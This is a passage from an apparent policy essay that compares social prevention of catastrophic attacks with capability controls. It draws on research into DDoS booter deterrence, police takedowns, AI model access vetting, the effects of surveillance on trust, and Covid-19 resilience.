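The evidence is stronger for diverting young offenders in general. The Youth Endowment Fund (2025) reviewed schemes that keep young people out of court and found, with moderate confidence, 14% less offending across 35 studies. A 14% cut in the number of willing attackers would lower a 55% yearly risk of catastrophe to about 50%. That would justify a cheap programme, but not removing other safeguards.

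### Can an advert prevent an attack?

The most striking claim for prevention concerns denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, and many customers wrongly believe buying one is legal. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency (NCA) used Google adverts to tell young people in Britain who searched for such services that the attacks were illegal. In January 2018 the adverts appeared about 12,700 times and drew 517 clicks.

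In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets before and during the advertising campaign. The slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attacks on Britain began growing again in August, two months after the adverts stopped. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

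Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked more by challenging the idea that booting was harmless and effectively legal than through ordinary fear of punishment. If so, the NCA prevented attacks without improving anybody's job, family or neighbourhood. The method would not work on someone planning a massacre, because they already know that murder is a crime.

Later campaigns were much less successful. Moneva and Leukfeldt tested seven campaigns run in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, using attack data from the same Cambridge research centre. They compared each country with similar ones that had no campaign. Five had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal but rose by 30% during one of the Dutch campaigns. With seven tests, there is a 30% chance that at least one result will look significant even if the adverts do nothing.

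Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the British result may have depended partly on home visits and workshops that the NCA was running at the same time. They also consider that the original finding may not have been robust. It rested mainly on a comparison between two countries, and attacks on Britain could have levelled off for another reason. The later study is the better guide to what adverts achieve on their own. Neither study measured the effect of home visits separately. It is reasonable to hope that these visits, which are more personal and more expensive than adverts, work, but there is no clear result to show it.

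### Arrests, takedowns and sanctions

Police have also arrested the people who run booters and seized their websites. Collier and colleagues measured the effects up to 2019. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger operation that began in December 2022. The first five rows of the table come from Collier and colleagues' study.

| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
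|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentences a man linked to vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
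| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | No clear change | None |

These effects are real but brief. A 32% fall that lasts ten weeks removes only about 6% of a year's attacks. Police could repeat the seizures every ten weeks, but the poor result in May 2023 suggests that later rounds may work less well. About half of the booters seized in December 2022 came back, typically within a day, and all of those seized in May 2023 came back. The revived sites had 80–90% fewer visitors, but the two largest booters had survived and new small ones soon made up the difference.

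The estimates also depend on judgement. Collier and colleagues looked first for unusual falls in the number of attacks and then matched them to events in the news, so some matches could be coincidences. Vu and colleagues used several independent datasets, which makes their result more reliable. But they treat their estimate as an upper limit on the effect of the December seizures, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway.

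Arrests made some offenders more worried. In research from 2014, booter operators were unconcerned about the police. Vu and colleagues found that after the 2022 operation, more forum users feared arrest and fewer thought the services were legal. This fits the general finding that the certainty of capture deters people more than the severity of punishment. Booter customers also have more to lose than a gunman who expects to die.

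Deterrence should be weaker in countries that do not extradite their citizens, but the evidence for this is thin. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks on American and German targets fell by a statistically significant amount while those on Russian targets did not, which Collier and colleagues connect with Russia's approach to extradition. However, the estimated fall was 16% for Russia and only 10% for Britain, where police made some of the arrests, and neither was significant. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge for the Dutch police's leading role.

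Fear of arrest can also lead someone to spread a capability. Mirai's creator published its code in September 2016, apparently to have an excuse for possessing a copy if the police came. Three weeks later an attack using Mirai disrupted Twitter, PayPal, Reddit and Netflix. A court eventually gave three young men probation and community service for their part in Mirai, partly because they had since helped investigators and industry, but nobody could withdraw the published code.

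Sanctions can affect criminals whom police cannot arrest, because they also apply to victims who pay ransoms. After the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian group Evil Corp in 2019, American victims risked breaking the law if they paid the group. It began using ransomware with other names, which made it harder for victims to know whom they were paying. Sanctions reduce the reward for some attacks, but they need constant updating and do little against people who aren't seeking money.

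### Restricting tools and giving defenders a head start

Small obstacles can stop customers who are not very committed. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. The control worked because most customers would not take an extra step to pay, so it succeeded without having to change anyone's motives or make an attack impossible. A serious criminal or a government would take that step without hesitation.

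Withdrawing a hacking tool after its release is much less effective. Artex, an open-source program for testing security, appeared in July 2026, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub, the main website for sharing code, on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that 8,427 Artex control panels had been found exposed on the internet by late November, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers. The removal may have slowed the tool's spread but didn't stop it.

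Vetting the users of the strongest models can work before a capability spreads. Unlike a general ban, it lets defenders look for the same flaws that attackers do, and a developer can admit the makers of important software first. But it would have done little about the attacks of autumn 2026, since weaker open models were good enough. The illegal resellers can also use one approved account to serve many people the developer never vetted, so the developer would have to monitor how customers use the model too.

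Early access is more useful in cybersecurity than in biology. Most vaccines can't be made in the few months before an open model catches up, but a software company can repair a flaw and send the fix to customers within days. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Large technology companies were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

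Defenders still can't use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, but a hospital could harm patients if its agent wrongly disconnected medical equipment. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. The FBI recommends automating a narrower set of responses, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating affected systems, and having people review them afterward.

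A head start also helps only if organisations install the repairs. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and early access lets software companies repair 900 of them before attackers get a similar model. An organisation that has installed 80% of the repairs by then still has 280 of the flaws, while one that has installed 40% still has 640. Giving the software companies more time to repair the last 100 flaws would remove at most 40 of the second organisation's 640, because it installs only 40% of repairs in time. Helping it install repairs as quickly as the first would remove 360.

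## Do the two approaches support or undermine each other?

Capability controls that watch people can damage the trust that social prevention depends on. Other controls, such as helping organisations install software patches or replacing household gas, treat nobody as a suspect. Social programmes can lose trust too if they double as surveillance. But the two approaches can also support each other. Controls give slow social change more time, and trusting societies seem to cope better when an attack gets through.

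### Can surveillance create attackers?

Bostrom gives little attention to how people enter the apocalyptic residual. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that its membership changes with people's experiences, and that totalitarianism is an important reason people enter it. The effect is named after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Red Guards beat her father to death and the authorities send her to a labour brigade. Later, at a secret military radio base, she invites an alien civilisation to invade the Earth.

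Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the residual. Some people adopt its contempt for human values, while others become so disappointed in the world that they lose their empathy. This could produce a vicious circle in which governments that fear a dangerous technology expand surveillance and policing, society drifts towards totalitarianism, and the drift radicalises more of the people the surveillance was meant to stop.

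The argument is based on a novel and on theories of totalitarianism, and the best-known real cases give it little support. Aum Shinrikyo, Bruce Ivins and Anders Breivik all came from democracies. Theodore Kaczynski fits better, since he attacked modern technology in his manifesto for destroying human freedom, but he lived in a democracy too. Even in the novel, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. Ćirković counts totalitarian ideologies as well as regimes, so Aum might qualify because it controlled its members so completely. But such a broad definition makes the claim hard to test, and Aum isn't evidence about the effects of state surveillance.

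The vicious circle could still exist in a weaker form. In the earlier probability model, surveillance lowers s, the share of attackers who succeed, but might raise N, the number of willing people. If it stops a share *a* of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, it makes things worse only when it multiplies N by more than

1 ÷ (1 − *a*)

Surveillance that stops 90% of attacks still reduces the total unless it increases the number of people willing to attack at least tenfold. If it stops only 10%, an increase of just over 11% is enough to cancel the benefit. Ćirković's objection is therefore strongest against programmes that anger many people and stop very few attacks.

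Ćirković also proposes a form of control that would not involve watching the public. Researchers would map possible technologies and how each leads to others, so that governments could steer research away from the most dangerous ones. Ćirković compares this to the mental map that lets a good mechanic find a fault among thousands of car parts. But a mechanic works on an existing machine, and predicting an invention is much harder. Ćirković accepts that something like Bostrom's universal surveillance might be necessary anyway if the world is unlucky enough.

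### What surveillance does to trust

East Germany provides the best evidence that surveillance can damage cohesion. Its secret police, the Stasi, recruited informers among people's colleagues, neighbours and friends. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares regions with different numbers of spies, including places on either side of administrative borders, to separate the effect of spying from other local differences. It finds that denser spying reduced people's trust in one another and in institutions, and that this effect persisted after reunification in 1990. Denser spying also lowered incomes and raised unemployment.

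Counter-terrorism policing in a democracy can also do damage, though it should do less than the Stasi, which served a dictatorship and persecuted peaceful critics. In 2010 residents of two largely Muslim areas of Birmingham, England, learned that a counter-terrorism fund had paid for more than 200 new cameras around their neighbourhoods, some of them hidden. Officials had said the cameras were meant to tackle ordinary crime. After protests the police apologised and later removed the cameras, and an independent review concluded that the scheme had damaged trust.

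New York's police spent years mapping the cafés, shops and mosques that Muslims used. In 2012 the head of the force's intelligence division testified that the unit responsible had produced no leads since he took over in 2006. If leads are a fair measure of the programme's value, *a* was close to zero, and even a tiny increase in hostility would have made the programme counterproductive. But neither case shows that surveillance led anyone to become a terrorist, and the evidence that it creates attackers is much weaker than the evidence that it reduces trust.

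Lost trust can increase the danger even if nobody becomes more hostile, because relatives may stop reporting. In the earlier example, reports from family and friends prevented 16 of every 100 attacks. If resentment of the police halved those reports, they would prevent only eight.

How much a control damages social cohesion should depend on whom it affects. A rule requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders burdens companies and laboratories, but most people will never notice it. Monitoring chatbot conversations affects hundreds of millions of users. Controls on materials may even protect privacy. If anyone could make a catastrophic weapon from household items, a government could do little to prevent its use except watch everybody. People who dislike surveillance therefore have a reason to support narrow capability controls while they still work.

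### When help doubles as security

Social programmes can cause similar harm when governments justify them as security measures. In its early years, Britain's Prevent programme gave councils money according to how many Muslims lived in their areas, and much of the money paid for ordinary community projects. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2010 that this had stigmatised and alienated the people whose cooperation Prevent needed. The following year, the government separated its work on integration from Prevent.

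A more extreme case occurred in Pakistan in 2011, when the CIA used a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover while trying to confirm that Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Abbottabad. After newspapers exposed the scheme, Taliban commanders banned polio vaccination in parts of the country, and gunmen murdered vaccinators. Militants had opposed vaccination before, so the CIA was not the only cause. But a security operation had made vaccination harder, and vaccination is one of the main defences against a biological attack.

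These cases are a good argument for funding youth clubs, mental health care and employment schemes to help people, and for judging them by how well they do that. If a club's purpose is to find future terrorists, a lonely teenager may avoid it.

Complete separation would also carry risks. In the Southport case, agencies shared too little information, and a youth worker who had promised total secrecy would have been unable to warn anyone. Doctors and therapists already handle this by explaining in advance that they will break confidentiality if someone's life is in danger. A narrow exception like this is easier to trust than a general duty to look for signs of extremism.

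### How fast does trust change?

Even without these setbacks, trust usually grows slowly. In Denmark, which had one of the largest increases on record, the share of survey respondents who said most people can be trusted rose from 47% in 1979 to 79% in 2009, about one percentage point a year. In the United States, the share fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, about a quarter of a point a year.

The adaptation buffer is the time before a dangerous capability spreads. If it lasted six months, trust rising at Denmark's pace would gain about half a point. Shamaileh's estimate, which is very uncertain, implies that this gain would prevent fewer than two domestic attacks over the next decade in a country that would otherwise have about 46. A government that waited for a dangerous capability to appear would therefore not have time to build enough trust to deal with it.

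Trust can change much faster in a crisis, as it did in Norway after Breivik's attack. *Does Trust Prevent Fear in the Aftermath of Terrorist Attacks?* (Enjolras, Steen-Johnsen and colleagues, 2019) reports a rise from 6.0 in April 2011 to 6.9 in August on a ten-point scale. But after the 2017 Barcelona attacks, average trust in Spain was 4.0 on a seven-point scale, slightly lower than the 4.3 measured before. Governments therefore can't plan on a sudden gain like Norway's.

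Because trust grows slowly, capability controls support cohesion mainly by giving it time to build. If trust rises as fast as it did in Denmark, a control that holds for ten years gives a country time to gain ten points, while one that holds for six months allows almost no gain. Restrictions on materials therefore help social policy more than restrictions on a model that competitors will soon match.

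### Did trust help against Covid-19?

A country's cohesion cannot change the motives of an attacker abroad, but it may reduce the harm the attacker does. The most relevant evidence comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) studied 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It adjusted infection rates for conditions such as season, altitude, population density and income, then tested 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society.

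Countries with more trust had fewer infections, but countries that scored well on preparedness did not. If trust caused the difference, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by 40.3% (95% uncertainty interval 24.3% to 51.4%). For trust in government, the figure was 12.9% (5.7% to 17.8%). The researchers tested each kind of trust separately, so the two figures overlap and can't be added together.

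Trust had no clear link with the share of infected people who died, which depended mainly on age. It seems to have helped people avoid infection rather than survive it. Vaccination is probably one reason, since richer and middle-income countries with more trust vaccinated more of their people. People may also be more willing to stay at home if they expect their neighbours to do the same.

A comparison between countries cannot establish that trust caused lower infection rates, because countries with more trust also tend to have less corruption and inequality. In China, most survey respondents say that others can be trusted, and an estimated one person per 1,000 was infected, but the country also had some of the strictest controls in the world. Researchers who compare countries this way can attribute to trust part of what the controls achieved.

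Other studies have found broadly similar results. *Association of COVID-19 outcomes with measures of institutional and interpersonal trust* (Rountree, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared 61 countries and found about 1,200 more Covid-19 deaths per million people in low-trust countries than in high-trust ones (95% confidence interval 511 to 1,890). *Covid-19* (Casey, 2023) studied a sample of mainly advanced countries and found fewer deaths where people trusted the government and one another. There was little sign that authoritarian governments did better than trusting societies.

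*Trust and inequality fuelling COVID-19 spread*, in The Biomedical Scientist, describes a study of 84 countries in which confidence in public institutions was associated with fewer deaths, but trust in other people and belonging to groups were associated with more. The study measured deaths over only 30 days. People with busy social lives may spread a new virus faster before anyone knows about it, then cooperate better once they know. If so, close communities would be at a disadvantage at the start of a biological attack, and early detection would matter even more for them.

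Trust also seems to affect how well controls work. *Resilience of countries to COVID-19 correlated with trust* (Lenton, Boulton and Scheffer, 2022) measured how quickly cases and deaths fell from their peaks in more than 150 countries. Both fell faster in countries with more trust, and where governments tightened restrictions when a wave arrived. Countries that kept strict rules in place throughout tended to have less trust and slower recoveries. Permanent restrictions may have reduced people's goodwill, or governments that could not count on cooperation may have seen no alternative. Every country where more than 40% of people trusted others brought new cases and deaths down almost completely, but so did several countries with less trust.

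Small changes in behaviour can have large effects on an outbreak. Suppose each infected person infects 1.5 others. If cooperation reduces that by 40%, to 0.9, the outbreak dies out. If a more contagious agent spreads to four others, the same cooperation only reduces this to 2.4, and the outbreak keeps growing until people become immune or take stronger measures.

Trust would do more to save lives in a disaster that people could survive than to prevent the collapse of civilisation. In the earlier example, 8,000 people were each willing to kill a million others, and 1,200 of them were enough to devastate civilisation. If trust cut the deaths from each attack by 40%, devastation would take 2,000 attackers, still far fewer than the 8,000 who were willing. Under Bostrom's assumption about how destructive a future technology might be, the same cut would lower the risk of devastation by only about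 4% to 7%. But it would save 400,000 lives in each attack that would otherwise kill a million.

### Does trust limit fear after an attack?

A frightened public may demand the broad surveillance that Ćirković warns about. Enjolras and colleagues cite research in which fear made people less tolerant of other groups and more supportive of aggressive foreign policies. If trust reduces fear, it could help a government keep its controls narrow after an attack.

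Researchers surveyed the same people before and after the attacks in Norway in 2011, Nice in 2016 and Barcelona in 2017. In all three countries, people who had trusted others more beforehand worried less afterwards about themselves or their families becoming victims. On a four-point scale of worry, the most and least trusting people differed by 0.4 points in Norway, 0.5 in Spain and 0.8 in France. Some of this difference existed before the attacks, and adjusting for earlier fear reduced it to about 0.3 points in both France and Spain. The Norwegian survey did not measure fear beforehand, so it cannot show whether trust changed people's reaction.

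The team also ran an experiment with about 2,000 people in each country. Some read a realistic news story about terrorists at large who were planning an attack on the capital, and others read about a mysterious stone slab. The terrorism story greatly increased anxiety in every country. In France, it raised anxiety less among trusting people. In Norway, trusting people were calmer to begin with, but the story raised their anxiety more than other people's. In Spain, trust made no significant difference. Trust therefore seems to offer at most modest protection against fear, and its effect varies by country.

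*Right-wing Terrorism and Out-group Trust* (Solheim, 2018) reports that Norwegians' trust in groups other than their own rose after the 2011 attacks. The attacker was a Norwegian who hated immigration, so people could reject his ideas by showing support for minorities. The result might have been very different if he had belonged to a minority.

### Which parts of resilience need trust?

Societies can also prepare for attacks without changing anyone's motives or restricting AI. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation, which means reducing the harm from an AI capability while taking its spread as given. They divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy. If criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords, a company can hide its employees' contact details (avoidance), train them to recognise the emails (defence), and plant false documents to mislead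 anyone who buys stolen files (remedy). Avoidance overlaps with capability controls because it includes limiting access to other things an attack needs. Defence and remedy are closer to what people usually mean by resilience.

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep adapting. A society adapts by identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. This requires capable institutions, a shared understanding of the danger and often cooperation between countries. The process can be slow. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its harm was well understood.

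Some of these measures need very little from the public, while others fail unless most people cooperate. The table gives examples for cyber and biological attacks.

| Measure | Equipment or money | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Backup power for hospitals | Generators and fuel | Hardly any |
| Rapid repair of a power grid | Spare parts, plans and practice | Hardly any from the public |
| Finding and repairing software flaws | AI tools and skilled staff | Some, between software makers and customers |
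| Sharing warnings about attacks | A secure network | A lot, between companies and with the government |
| Cleaner indoor air | Filters and ventilation | Hardly any |
| Vaccination | Research, factories and stocks | A lot, from most of the population |
| Isolating infected people | Tests and sick pay | A lot, in officials and other people |

Resilience to cyberattacks depends mostly on equipment and a fairly small number of professionals. A divided country could still protect its hospitals and power grid well if it spent enough money and hired competent people. More trust could sometimes even be harmful, since a trusting employee may be easier to fool with a phishing email.

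Biological attacks are different because the defence depends partly on the public. Suppose a vaccine prevents 90% of deaths among those who take it. If 80% of people take it, 28% of the deaths that would have occurred without a vaccine still happen. Rountree and colleagues found that low-trust countries vaccinated 16.6 fewer people per 100. If uptake were lower by that much, 43% of the deaths would still happen.

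Equipment can replace some of this cooperation. A ventilation system protects people who refuse vaccines and distrust the government, much as the new household gas protected people regardless of their state of mind. Installing ventilation is also faster than building trust. Such equipment is the best investment for a country that starts with little trust or has little time.

Where a government needs the public's cooperation, it may be able to work through people the public already trusts. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* describes how Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households every day during the West African Ebola epidemic and identify anyone infected. People the community knew carried out this surveillance, for a purpose everyone could see.
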